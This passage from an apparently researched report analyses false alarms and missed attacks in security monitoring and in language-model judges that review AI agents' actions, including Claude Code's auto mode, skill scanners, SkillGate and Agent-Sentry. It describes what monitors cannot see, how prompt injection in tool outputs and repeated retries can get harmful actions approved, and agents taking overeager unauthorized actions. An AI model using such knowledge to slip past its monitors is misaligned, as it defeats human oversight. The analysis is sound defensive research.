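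A language-model judge can make the paradox better or worse, depending on which operations people review. If they review the operations the judge has allowed, a better judge leaves them fewer attacks to find among just as many harmless operations. Attacks are more common in a queue of flagged operations when the judge raises fewer false alarms. The earlier review-queue example assumed that analysts recognize every attack they review. If they miss more attacks when attacks are rare, the strict judge's disadvantage is even larger than calculated there.

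Evidence for the cry-wolf effect in security is thinner. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* is probably the closest test. Participants sorted simulated alarms from an intrusion detector. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The group with more false alarms took longer and had lower precision, but it did not catch significantly fewer real attacks.

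The base rate alone could explain the loss of precision. If people in both groups confirmed 80% of the real alarms and 20% of the false ones, their precision would be 80% in the first group and about 39% in the second. The extra time is harder to explain this way, and it is evidence against the idea that people facing many false alarms stop checking them carefully.

A short experiment, though, is a weak test of an effect that may take months to develop. Participants who know their only task is to sort alarms will probably keep trying. An analyst who has dismissed the same alarm every night for a year, with other work waiting, has far more reason to stop trying. Ndichu and colleagues describe several ways analysts cope with a stream of alarms, including suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the scores tools assign.

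Some of this behavior is reasonable. If 999 of the last 1,000 alarms from a rule were false, an analyst should expect the next one to be false and spend little time on it, unless something about it looks different. The mistake is to stop noticing when an alarm does look different. In Anthropic's experiment, the command was clearly dangerous, and reading it should have been enough to see that.

### Trusting a "safe" verdict

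People can also make the opposite mistake of trusting a judge too much when it reports no threat. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations who had used language models. SOC staff have traditionally complained most about false positives, but these practitioners worried more about attacks that analysts would miss by relying on a model. Most rejected using language models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. The interviewers asked participants to assess a list of five risks that included over-reliance, which partly explains its prominence. The interviews also recorded what participants expected and did not measure actual errors.

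*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a randomized trial at Microsoft in which 167 professional analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and a short justification. The remaining 59 got the emails in the order that the agent had chosen but did not know that an agent was involved.

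The agent had classified all the emails in the collection correctly, so Bono created errors. For some malicious emails, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and borrowed a plausible justification from a similar harmless email. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails included one attack labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

| Emails in the queue | Analysts' error | Control group | Group that saw verdicts |
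|---|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks wrongly cleared by the agent | Missed | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless emails correctly cleared | Flagged | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Flagged | 48% | 54% |
| Attacks correctly flagged | Missed | 18% | 12% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 2.7 times as often as those who saw no verdict. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with about 50 people in each group, the true difference in miss rates could be between about 12 and 46 percentage points.

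The same trust also prevented many false alarms. Each queue contained 19 harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared. Per queue, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts flagged about four fewer of these emails but missed 0.29 more attacks, or about 14 false alarms avoided for each additional miss. Trusting the agent was slightly better overall if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but worse if it is 20 times as bad.

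The experiment also gave analysts reason to agree with the agent. Bono told this group that about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queue. Analysts earned four points for recognizing an attack and one for recognizing a harmless email, so flagging an email raised their expected score only if it had more than a 20% chance of being malicious. An email that the agent had cleared had about a 5% chance, so analysts were right to agree unless the email itself looked suspicious. But the control group caught 83% of these same attacks from the emails alone, so the verdict apparently led some analysts to overlook evidence they would otherwise have used.

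Bono reports that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without question. They spent more time on malicious emails than the control group did. They accepted the agent's false alarms slightly more often than the control group made the same mistake unaided. The difference was not statistically significant, though the sample is too small to rule out an effect of up to about 25 percentage points. The control group also misjudged nearly half of the emails the agent wrongly flagged, so the agent's false alarms could add fewer errors.

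Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent classifies as harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that this reduces protection only slightly, because analysts usually agree with such verdicts. But the analysts in the trial still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. At the trial's error rates, analysts would catch about 81% of all attacks if they reviewed the whole queue with the agent's help, compared with 70% if they reviewed only the emails it flagged. Reviewing only flagged emails saves a great deal of time, and the trial's artificial errors made the agent look worse than it was on the real emails, but the additional missed attacks are not negligible.

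Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The study covers phishing emails, which an analyst can often judge by reading the message. An analyst who sees a restart command marked "safe" may have much less to check the verdict against.

A reassuring verdict may also rest on little evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) examined five ways of using language models to investigate alerts, on a set that included 225 attacks. The models ran at least one search that returned nothing in 97 to 208 of the attack investigations, depending on the method. When a model reached its decision without having retrieved any records, it often dismissed the attack. An analyst who reads only the verdict can't tell whether the model judged the activity harmless after examining records or never retrieved any. A second model wouldn't always help, since all five methods missed the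 same 26 attacks.

An organization can build this trust into its software by letting "benign" verdicts close alerts. Canale simulated this with 73 attack cases. When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated SOC contained 32 of the attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. In the automatic version, the software isolated the affected machine or account immediately after a confident "malicious" verdict and closed the alert after a "benign" verdict, and people reviewed the rest. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes and the number of reviews fell from 76 a day to 6, but the SOC contained only 17 attacks. About 2 of the 16 automatic actions a day also hit legitimate activity, such as an engineer working on an incident.

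Some evidence of healthy skepticism comes from a working SOC that gave its analysts an AI companion to draft verdicts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports seven tickets on which the companion and the analyst disagreed. In all seven, the companion's draft verdict was "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the companion, which had treated a reference in the alert's documentation as evidence about the computer in question. In other tickets, the two interpreted the same facts differently. The analysts considered an incident benign if the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

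These analysts were willing to overrule an alarm, but they never labeled a ticket "malicious" that the companion labeled "benign". Either the companion never cleared a real attack, or the analysts never noticed when it did. Comparing their verdicts can't show which.

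## How false alarms let real attacks through

A detector that can spot an attack may still fail to stop it, partly because of its earlier false alarms. People may dismiss the real alarm as another false one, or may already have switched off the rule that would have raised it. Some organizations also add a filter to remove false alarms, and the filter can discard real findings too.

False alarms cause a missed attack when they change what people or software do and that change lets the attack through. Most of the available evidence establishes only one of these two steps.

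### A real alarm mistaken for a false one

In March 2023, hackers linked to North Korea hid malware in the desktop app of 3CX, which sells business phone software to more than 600,000 customers. This was a supply-chain attack, in which victims get the malware from a supplier they trust. 3CX had itself been compromised this way when an employee downloaded infected software from another company's website, according to Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*.

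The alarms in the 3CX case came from conventional security products, not language models. On March 22, the security company SentinelOne began to see a spike in detections of the 3CX app, and its software quarantined the installers by default. The software flagged the app for its behavior, not because it matched known malware. Customers complained on 3CX's forum that SentinelOne had removed their phone app. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that the forum's moderators seemed to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company.

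A second security company, CrowdStrike, published its findings on March 29. The next morning, eight days after the first detections, 3CX issued a security alert that named the affected versions and advised customers to use its web app instead.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, had seen an antivirus alert the week before. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, Galea said that security products flagged the company's apps quite often because of the way internet phone software works, and admitted that "we didn't take it that seriously." This is unusually direct evidence that earlier false alarms led someone to dismiss a real one, because Galea made the decision himself, explained it within days, and had little to gain from admitting it.

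But Galea gave another reason. 3CX had uploaded the app to VirusTotal, which runs a file past many antivirus engines, and none of them flagged it. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) excerpts a later email to The Register in which Galea denied that the company had ignored the alerts and said that it had checked VirusTotal again a few days later, with the same result. If VirusTotal had flagged the app, 3CX might have acted sooner despite its history of false alarms. That history probably contributed to the delay, but nobody can say how much.

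The clean scans were weaker evidence than they seemed, because an antivirus engine can easily miss new malware in a file. Behavioral detection exists for that reason. In the MalTool study, VirusTotal flagged only 0.3% of the tools in which researchers had planted attacks. Repeating the scan a few days later added little, because it was the same kind of check. The spike in detections was a better clue, although a harmless update can also set off a burst of false alarms.

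A test by the security company Fortinet supports Galea's claim that the app often caused false alarms. Fortinet's product raised an alert when someone installed either the compromised or the clean version, because both open a network port and wait for connections. It raised a different alert when the compromised app loaded its final piece of malware, and Fortinet says alerts of this type are rarely false. Someone who thought of both as "another 3CX alert" would have missed the difference.

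The delay mattered because, according to Fortinet, the compromised app waited seven days after installation before it fetched its last stage, which collected information about the computer and the user's browsing. An organization that removed the app within those seven days would have avoided that stage. 3CX said the vast majority of affected systems never received the later stages. None of these companies reports how many of the remaining victims an earlier warning would have protected.

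Fortinet reports that many organizations took the alarms for false positives and set exceptions in their security software. The security company ReversingLabs reports the same of firms that manage security for others. An exception for the harmless network-port alert would have left the more serious alert working, but Fortinet describes many of the exceptions as poorly scoped, so these organizations switched off some of their protection during a real attack. Neither company says how many organizations did this, and both sell security products. It is unclear whether the organizations were reacting to earlier false alarms or had misjudged this one.

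### Switching off the source of the alarms

An exception can outlast the problem that led to it. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) measured how long exceptions last in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organizations use. Each rule describes a pattern to look for in computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer can add an exception, called an exclusion, that specifies when the rule should not raise an alert.

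One rule, for example, raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Microsoft's Defender antivirus removes and re-adds its own tasks during upgrades, so every upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022, a maintainer added an exclusion to stop these alerts. The decision was reasonable, but the rule includes no date or condition for reconsidering it.

The researchers examined 8,234 revisions to 2,355 rules over about nine years. They counted a revision as adding an exclusion if it expanded the rule's exclusions without also expanding what the rule looked for. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and withdrew them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 ended up wider.

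Exclusions are rarely removed. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 89.9% are still in force after one year and 86.7% after three, adjusting for those too recent to have been followed that long. About three-quarters of the removals happened within the first year. The average rule had fewer than 0.1 net exclusions in the early years and about 0.57 by 2026, so exclusions have grown faster than the number of rules.

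These figures are approximate. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed 48 of the 58 detected additions that could be judged, which suggests that the true number of additions is closer to 1,360. Some apparent removals were only changes in wording. For example, one rule flags programs that load a Windows component used to manage backup snapshots, as backup software does routinely and ransomware does just before it encrypts files. Maintainers gave this rule 27 exclusions and later replaced three of them with differently written versions.

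The same rule has a broad exclusion for installed programs. According to a comment in the rule, each organization should replace this exclusion with the exact software it uses. The exclusion has not changed in three and a half years, and every organization that copies the rule gets it too, unless someone reads and follows the comment.

Maintainers' notes on their revisions are good evidence that false alarms cause many of these exclusions. Dhananjeyan and U searched the notes for words such as "false positive" and "noisy". Such words appeared in 30.9% of the notes they could match to added exclusions, compared with 3.0% of the notes for revisions that neither added nor removed an exclusion. Many notes are too brief to give a reason, so the true share of exclusions caused by false alarms is probably higher.

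The exclusions create a real risk because a rule cannot raise an alert on activity it excludes, and attackers can make their activity resemble routine administration. But the study does not show that the exclusions let attacks through. The researchers examined only the text of the rules and observed no attacks. They also had no data from the organizations that use the rules, and those organizations may edit the rules or have other defenses.

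The survival rate does not prove neglect, because an exclusion for backup software, for example, should last as long as people use that software. It is more worrying that exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the collection's only coverage of an attack technique as on rules whose technique was also covered by others (p = 0.49). If maintainers reviewed exclusions according to the damage they might do, those on the only-coverage rules should have been removed sooner. There were only 71 of these, however, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

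Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions last because they remove the alerts that would prompt someone to review them. This is plausible and fits the lack of later removals, but they did not test it.

Users of coding agents can similarly switch off permission prompts by creating an allow-rule, which lets certain commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. It says 5% allowed any shell command and "another 43%" allowed a whole programming language, such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything a shell command can, so the second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first.

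These percentages seem more likely to be shares of all active users, in which case about 97% of the people with an allow-rule had made it broad enough to permit almost anything. If they are shares of the people with a rule, the figure is 48%. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

It is less clear that false alarms drove people to do this than it is for the detection rules. Anthropic did not report asking users why they created allow-rules. It says that one customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks, but this is one company's experience, reported in an article promoting the product. Some users may have had better reasons, such as running the agent on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it.

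More attacks can succeed when users remove the checks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which text planted in outside content tried to make an agent do something harmful. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded when a judge reviewed the agent's actions, and 19.03% succeeded in Full Access mode. Anthropic's newest models resisted nearly all the attacks even without a judge. On average, 0.09% of attacks on them succeeded with permission checks off, and none succeeded in auto mode.

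The effect of switching off a judge therefore depends heavily on how well the agent resists attacks on its own. The comparison is imperfect because Full Access may remove other restrictions along with the judge, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The experiment also did not test allow-rules. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest rules and sends the commands they cover to its judge, but narrower rules still let commands skip it. The broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

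### Valid findings that a detector discards

Software can dismiss a real alarm too. In the skill-hub study, Yang and colleagues read the reports and logs for each malicious skill that a detector had allowed, to see whether the detector had found the malicious part. The table covers the detectors that used a language model. It combines the results for all three models, so one skill can count up to three times, and leaves out misses that the researchers attributed to wrong labels.

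| Detector | Misses | Attack never identified | Attack identified but not blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| skill-scanner | 185 | 66 | 119 (64.3%) |
| SkillSpector | 446 | 134 | 312 (70.0%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 399 | 47 | 352 (88.2%) |
| skill-vetter | 167 | 16 | 151 (90.4%) |

When detectors used only rules, about 16% of their misses were of this kind. Most happened because no rule matched the attack. Language models are much better at detecting attacks, so a larger share of the remaining failures comes from how the detector handles its findings.

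Some attacks that a language-model detector never identified looked like ordinary setup steps. One skill for summarizing YouTube videos told users to copy a script from an outside site and run it, supposedly to install a required program. DeepSeek-V4 treated this as a normal installation step and reported no threat. SkillSpector made the opposite mistake with the SDKMAN installer.

In 350 of the 934 misses where the detector had identified the attack, it rated the finding too low to block the skill. The paper gives an example from skillscan-security, which uses only rules but fails in the same way. It detected a skill's upload of customer data but reported it as undeclared network access of medium severity, which was not enough for a block. A higher severity would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked many legitimate skills, because the same rule often matches them. The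 lower severity limits false alarms and also lets attacks through, but Yang and colleagues do not show that it was chosen because of earlier false alarms.

In another 475 misses, skill-vetter or AI-Infra-Guard found the attack and then dismissed it. The most common reason, in 182 cases, was that the skill contained no executable code to carry out the malicious instructions. The lack of code doesn't make such a skill safe, because an agent that reads the instructions can follow them itself.

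In 85 cases, the detector found no direct harm. One skill changed the registry a computer would use for future software package downloads. Skill-vetter identified the risk of tampered packages but allowed the skill because the change itself did no damage. Companies also switch to their own registries for good reasons, so a judge that blocked every such change would raise false alarms. To decide correctly, it would need information about who controls the new registry.

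Skill-vetter allowed 19 more on the condition that the user fix them first. It found that a skill called project-init would download and run unverified code, and advised users to remove that step or check the code. But its verdict did not block the skill, so anyone who read only the verdict would have installed it unchanged.

AI-Infra-Guard dismissed 120 findings as outside its scope. In one, a financial analysis skill told the agent to bias its company valuations. The detector classified this as a compliance issue, not a security threat, and some people would agree. These misses partly reflect disagreement about what counts as malicious, as did some of the false alarms on skills.

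In these cases, the detectors' own records show that they found an attack and later dismissed it, but a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. Yang and colleagues did not compare AI-Infra-Guard's results with and without its review stage, which is meant to remove false positives, so they could not measure that stage's effect.

In 109 cases, SkillSpector blocked a malicious skill when it used only rules but allowed the same skill when it also used a language model. Any findings the model adds can only raise the risk score, so the model's review of the findings must have caused these misses, except for any due to random variation between runs.

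The effect was largest on MalWild, the dataset of skills from public registries. The published recall and F1 scores imply these totals:

| SkillSpector setting | Malicious skills blocked (of 95) | Benign skills blocked (of 34) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rules only | 91 | 4 |
| With Qwen3.6 | 46 | 4 |
| With DeepSeek-V4 | 74 | 5 |
| With GPT-5.4 | 94 | 13 |

Adding Qwen3.6 halved the number of attacks that SkillSpector caught on this dataset without reducing its false alarms. The poor performance persisted across three runs. Verdicts changed for 57.4% of the MalWild skills, but the overall F1 score stayed near 0.65, compared with 0.96 for rules alone.

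Part of the problem may be that the review discards findings with a confidence below 0.6. If the model's confidence were calibrated, some of those findings would have nearly a 60% chance of being real. When a decision rested on a single finding, discarding it at that level would make sense only if a missed attack were less serious than a false alarm.

MalWild is atypical, though. Across all seven datasets, adding Qwen3.6 cut false alarms and still caught more attacks, because the model found more attacks on its own than its review discarded. Other filters let more attacks through. The model in Canale's simulated company dismissed many real attacks along with the false positives, and the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode greatly reduces false alarms but more than doubles the miss rate.

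## Ways to cut false alarms, and what each costs

Recalibrating scores and setting thresholds based on how serious each error is help an operator balance false alarms against misses, but they don't make the judge better at telling attacks from legitimate work. That requires more reasoning, a better question or information the judge didn't have. Adding a sentence that states what the user permits reduced both false alarms and misses in permission checkers, but somebody has to write that sentence for each task. Developers have also tried remedies that require less work from users.

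### A second look at flagged actions

Claude Code's auto mode appeared as a research preview in Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026). In the version Anthropic described at launch, an action passes through up to three checks.

The first way is to let fixed rules allow some actions without a model. Tools that can't change anything, such as file readers and text search, run immediately. So do commands covered by a narrow rule the user has written, such as one allowing a code formatter. Edits to files inside the project are also allowed, because the user can review them through version control. In the certificate job, the agent could open the private key with its file-reading tool without a judge reviewing that step. Writing to /etc/letsencrypt and restarting the web server would still need a judge's approval.

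The second check is a fast filter. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch), instructed to err on the side of blocking, answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, a third check makes the final decision. The same model gets the same input, but with a different final instruction to reason carefully before answering.

Both model checks use a prompt with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass-deleting cloud storage, turning off logs and running production deployments. The prompt then lists exceptions, including standard uses of credentials and installing packages the project already declares. Last, the model considers what the user authorized. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

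Anthropic measured the filter alone and the full system on three sets of actions.

| | False positives, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check sees only what the filter has flagged, so it can clear an action but never add an alarm. Each rate for the full system is therefore a product:

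Recall = filter's recall × share of real alarms that reasoning keeps = 93.4% × 89% = 83%

False-positive rate = filter's rate × share of false alarms that reasoning keeps = 8.5% × 4.7% = 0.4%

Whether this is a good trade depends on the base rate of harmful actions. The reasoning check prevents about 780 false blocks for each additional miss if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and about 77 if 1 in 100 is. Most operators would accept either ratio unless a single miss could be disastrous.

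The miss rate is the less reliable of the two measurements. It is based on only 52 actions, of which 9 (17%) were missed, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, because the 52 came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging the user's consent. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

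### What auto mode hides from its judge

The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and their parameters). Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could use them to talk the judge into a bad decision, for example by claiming that it owns the files it wants to delete.

It also removes tool outputs, such as the contents of files and web pages, because attackers plant instructions there. For example, a file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to a website for "validation". The judge never sees the file, so the file can't mislead it. If the agent obeys, the judge sees a command that sends passwords to an outside address, which the user never requested.

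In Anthropic's other tests, adding the explanations and outputs made the judge worse on the overeager actions. Showing it only tool calls, without the user's messages, gave the lowest miss rate, but the judge then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

If the judge can't see command outputs and a user says "cancel my job", it can't tell whether the agent looked up the job ID abc123 or made it up before cancelling that job. In the permission-checking study, showing the judge command outputs nearly eliminated missed job cancellations once the scope was stated. Auto mode gives up that benefit for protection against planted text. A separate detector scans the outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an injection. It doesn't block anything, so its false alarms should do little harm.

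Users can give the judge some of the missing context by listing their company's repositories, storage and internal services as trusted in the settings. By default, the judge treats only the code repository the agent is working in as trusted, so sending data to the company's own storage may look like a leak. Users have to write this list only once, unlike a scope statement, but it describes where data may go, not what a particular task permits.

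### When a false block costs only a retry

When auto mode denies an action, it gives the agent a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says a false alarm then leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. After three denials in a row or 20 in total, the session stops and a person takes over. If the agent has no user interface, the process ends instead.

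How soon an agent doing only legitimate work reaches 20 denials depends on the kind of work. It would take about 5,000 checked actions at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, but only about 54 at the 37% rate that Claude Code's checker had on authorized operations work.

Having to retry is also a minor setback only if there is another way to do the job. An agent blocked from posting a script on a public site can save it locally instead, but an agent that has to restart a web server has no milder option. Certificate renewals often run on a schedule, with nobody there to take over if the agent is blocked.

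Retries can also let harmful actions through. If the judge misses 17% of them and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three versions of a harmful action will get at least one approved 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge that catches one version will often catch the others. Anthropic's limit on denials is meant to stop an agent that keeps trying.

The error rates in the table describe the March version of auto mode, which has since changed. Anthropic warned in March that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, where many privileged operations take place. In May, Anthropic extended auto mode to its Pro plan. Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* (2026) reports that new rules in July blocked tampering with session records and required confirmation before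 certain recursive deletions whose targets auto mode couldn't determine. In August, auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans, a change Anthropic supported with its 1,053-tester experiment. In October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three plans.

### Asking what an operation is for

In the skill-hub study, Yang and colleagues tried to correct the judge's reasoning directly. They added two blocks of text to skill-vetter's instructions, based on the mistakes they had found in all six detectors.

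Under the block of instructions on false alarms, the judge must find evidence of harm in the skill itself, not just speculate about misuse. Logging in to a service or transferring data that the task requires is not theft, so the judge must identify an unauthorized recipient or purpose before reporting a credential problem. Installing a package from a well-known repository counts as benign. Missing code or an unverified download is a reason for uncertainty, not rejection. ClawCall's key and the SDKMAN installer should both pass under these rules.

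The other block concerns missed attacks. It tells the judge not to dismiss an attack it has already identified on the grounds that the skill contains no executable code, the harm comes later, or the user could remove the dangerous part.

The researchers tested the original and revised instructions with three models on three sets of skills, running each combination three times. Two sets contained new samples from datasets used in the error analysis. The third, SkillSafetyBench, was new to the study.

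They compared the versions by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Average F1 rose in eight of the nine settings. The false-positive and miss rates here are calculated from the published counts. They are approximate because the researchers left out scans that gave no verdict.

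| Dataset and model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MalSkillBench, Qwen3.6 | 8.5% → 5.1% | 15.1% → 13.1% | 0.878 → 0.905 |
| MalSkillBench, GPT-5.4 | 44.2% → 5.8% | 7.1% → 4.2% | 0.784 → 0.950 |
| MalSkillBench, DeepSeek-V4 | 12.9% → 3.3% | 13.5% → 9.5% | 0.867 → 0.933 |
| SkillTrustBench, Qwen3.6 | 3.8% → 1.8% | 5.8% → 4.9% | 0.952 → 0.966 |
| SkillTrustBench, GPT-5.4 | 35.3% → 10.0% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 0.846 → 0.946 |
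| SkillTrustBench, DeepSeek-V4 | 3.8% → 1.5% | 3.8% → 4.2% | 0.962 → 0.971 |
| SkillSafetyBench, Qwen3.6 | 1.5% → 0.6% | 71.0% → 74.2% | 0.445 → 0.402 |
| SkillSafetyBench, GPT-5.4 | 6.9% → 1.5% | 34.0% → 21.0% | 0.772 → 0.877 |
| SkillSafetyBench, DeepSeek-V4 | 0.3% → 0.3% | 66.9% → 42.4% | 0.496 → 0.723 |

DeepSeek-V4 had the largest gain in F1, 22.7 points on SkillSafetyBench, entirely from catching more attacks. It had almost no false alarms there to begin with. The best result for false alarms was GPT-5.4's on MalSkillBench, where it blocked roughly 58 fewer of the 150 benign skills and also missed slightly fewer attacks. It had been by far the strictest model under the original instructions, so it had the most to gain from an explanation of what is normal.

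False alarms and misses both fell in five settings. In three others, false alarms fell but misses rose slightly. F1 also fell in one of those three, Qwen3.6 on SkillSafetyBench, because the judge already raised few false alarms and missed most of the attacks.

The researchers tested the two blocks together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The test apparently also left out the kind of skill that caused the most trouble, since the main study had already used all the eligible skills from public registries. An attacker could also exploit the rule about well-known repositories. TeamPCP, for example, spread its malware through updates to legitimate developer tools.

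### Cheap screening before the judge

A judge can't raise false alarms on skills it isn't given. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the skill-hub study, describes a detector that screens out most skills before they reach the judge. It first searches a skill's text for 530 patterns, such as a path to cloud credentials or a command that decodes hidden text and runs it. If nothing matches, the skill passes. Otherwise, the detector sends up to 20 passages around the matches to GPT-5.4-mini, which labels the skill safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence rating.

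The test set had 1,500 benign skills from public sources and 150 malicious ones that people wrote for the benchmark. The screen alone caught 90.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 27.1% of the benign ones. With the judge, SkillGate caught 76.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.13% of the benign ones, averaged over three runs. The judge removed about 389 false alarms and 20 real detections, leaving 4% of the screen's false alarms and 85% of its real detections. That is close to what the reasoning check in auto mode achieved.

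Sending every skill to the judge in full gave a recall of 80.4% and a false-positive rate of 1.76%. By comparison, screening missed a few more attacks and raised fewer false alarms, but its main benefit was lower cost, because it cut the text sent to the model by 77%.

The false-positive rate is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because the three runs flagged 7, 24 and 20 benign skills. The researchers think the provider may have updated the model between runs.

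They argue that the severity of false alarms matters more than their total number. A mild finding might add a warning to a page, while a high or critical one usually stops the installation. Their results show how far the number of severe false alarms can differ from the total. They chose the most favorable threshold for the two detectors that follow SkillGate and ClawVet's own best one.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged (of 1,500) | Flagged as high or critical |
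|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 17 | 3 |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with a model | 18.0% | 11 | 11 |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 47.3% | 261 | 19 |
| ClawVet, rules only | 89.3% | 756 | 296 |

Cisco's scanner with a model raised the fewest false alarms, 11 in total, but all of them were critical, and it found fewer than one in five attacks.

The argument is sound, but it applies only if the software lets users proceed after mild findings. By default, SkillGate quarantines a skill that its judge labels suspicious with a confidence of at least 0.5, and its wrapper for the usual installation command also cancels the installation in that case. Quarantining a harmless skill therefore stops the user just as blocking it would. The researchers also report recall only for all findings together, so blocking only severe findings may stop well under 76.9% of attacks.

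The comparison with Cisco's scanner depends heavily on settings. In the skill-hub study, it caught at least 97% of the malicious skills in what seems to be the same collection, but also blocked about one in seven benign ones.

A screen also limits recall, because the judge can't catch an attack that the screen doesn't pass on. Attacks written as plain instructions are a particular risk. In the skill-hub study, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of the attacks in one dataset of this kind with rules alone, and 96.8% when Qwen3.6 also read the skills. SkillGate's developers assumed an attacker who had not studied its patterns, although the patterns are public.

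### Tracking where a value came from

A permission checker can also use records of where an agent got its information. In a bank transfer, for instance, an account number from the user's message is less suspicious than one from an email. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) tested a defense that records the source of every value an agent passes to a tool and learns from earlier runs which combinations are normal.

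Agent-Sentry checks actions in three layers. The first is a small statistical model that estimates the probability that an action is malicious. It uses features such as the order of the agent's steps and the share of values from untrusted sources, and never reads the text of the outside material. It allows actions below 0.33 and blocks those at 0.66 or above. The second layer takes the actions in between and allows those whose sensitive values, such as recipients and accounts, have appeared in legitimate runs and come from a trusted source. The third layer, a language-model judge, decides the rest by comparing each action with the user's request.

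Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains an account number the agent has never used. The first layer finds a sensitive value from an untrusted source, and the second finds an unfamiliar account. Only the judge can consider that the user asked for this payment. It should refuse if the number comes from a line in the file with instructions to use a different account, but it would probably approve a forged bill that looks ordinary.

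On 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents, the system blocked 3.6% of legitimate runs and missed 3.2% of successful attacks. The judge had to decide only 3.1% of the actions. Working alone with a carefully tuned prompt, the same judge blocked 2.0% of legitimate runs and missed 4.6% of attacks. The extra layers therefore slightly increased false alarms on this test, but they made the system faster and less dependent on the prompt. With an untuned prompt, the judge alone blocked 18% of legitimate runs and missed 24.5% of attacks.

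The system blocked much more legitimate work on unfamiliar tasks. When Sequeira and colleagues trained it on their own benchmark and tested it on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it blocked 35.6% of legitimate runs and missed 9.1% of attacks. A version with handwritten detectors in the first layer blocked 20.9% of legitimate runs. Requests in those benchmarks often require the agent to take every detail from a file or message, which a system trained on more explicit requests mistakes for an injection. Ahad and colleagues found the same weakness in a different score.

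The paper's headline result for those tasks is that the handwritten version allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks, but it was tested on the same runs it was fitted to. On held-out runs, it allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks.

Stricter systems can block far more legitimate runs. On the same tasks, CaMeL, which separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of legitimate runs. Progent, which enforces written rules about tools and their inputs, allowed 93.7% of legitimate runs on those tasks and 69.2% on Agent-Sentry's benchmark. One of Progent's problems was that some users legitimately wanted to email an address that an attacker also used, so a list of permitted recipients would sometimes be wrong whether or not it included that address.

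None of the seven agents administered servers. The records are also less reliable than they sound, because the agent itself reports where each value came from. Agent-Sentry checks some of these reports against the source text.

### Rules and a sandbox outside the model

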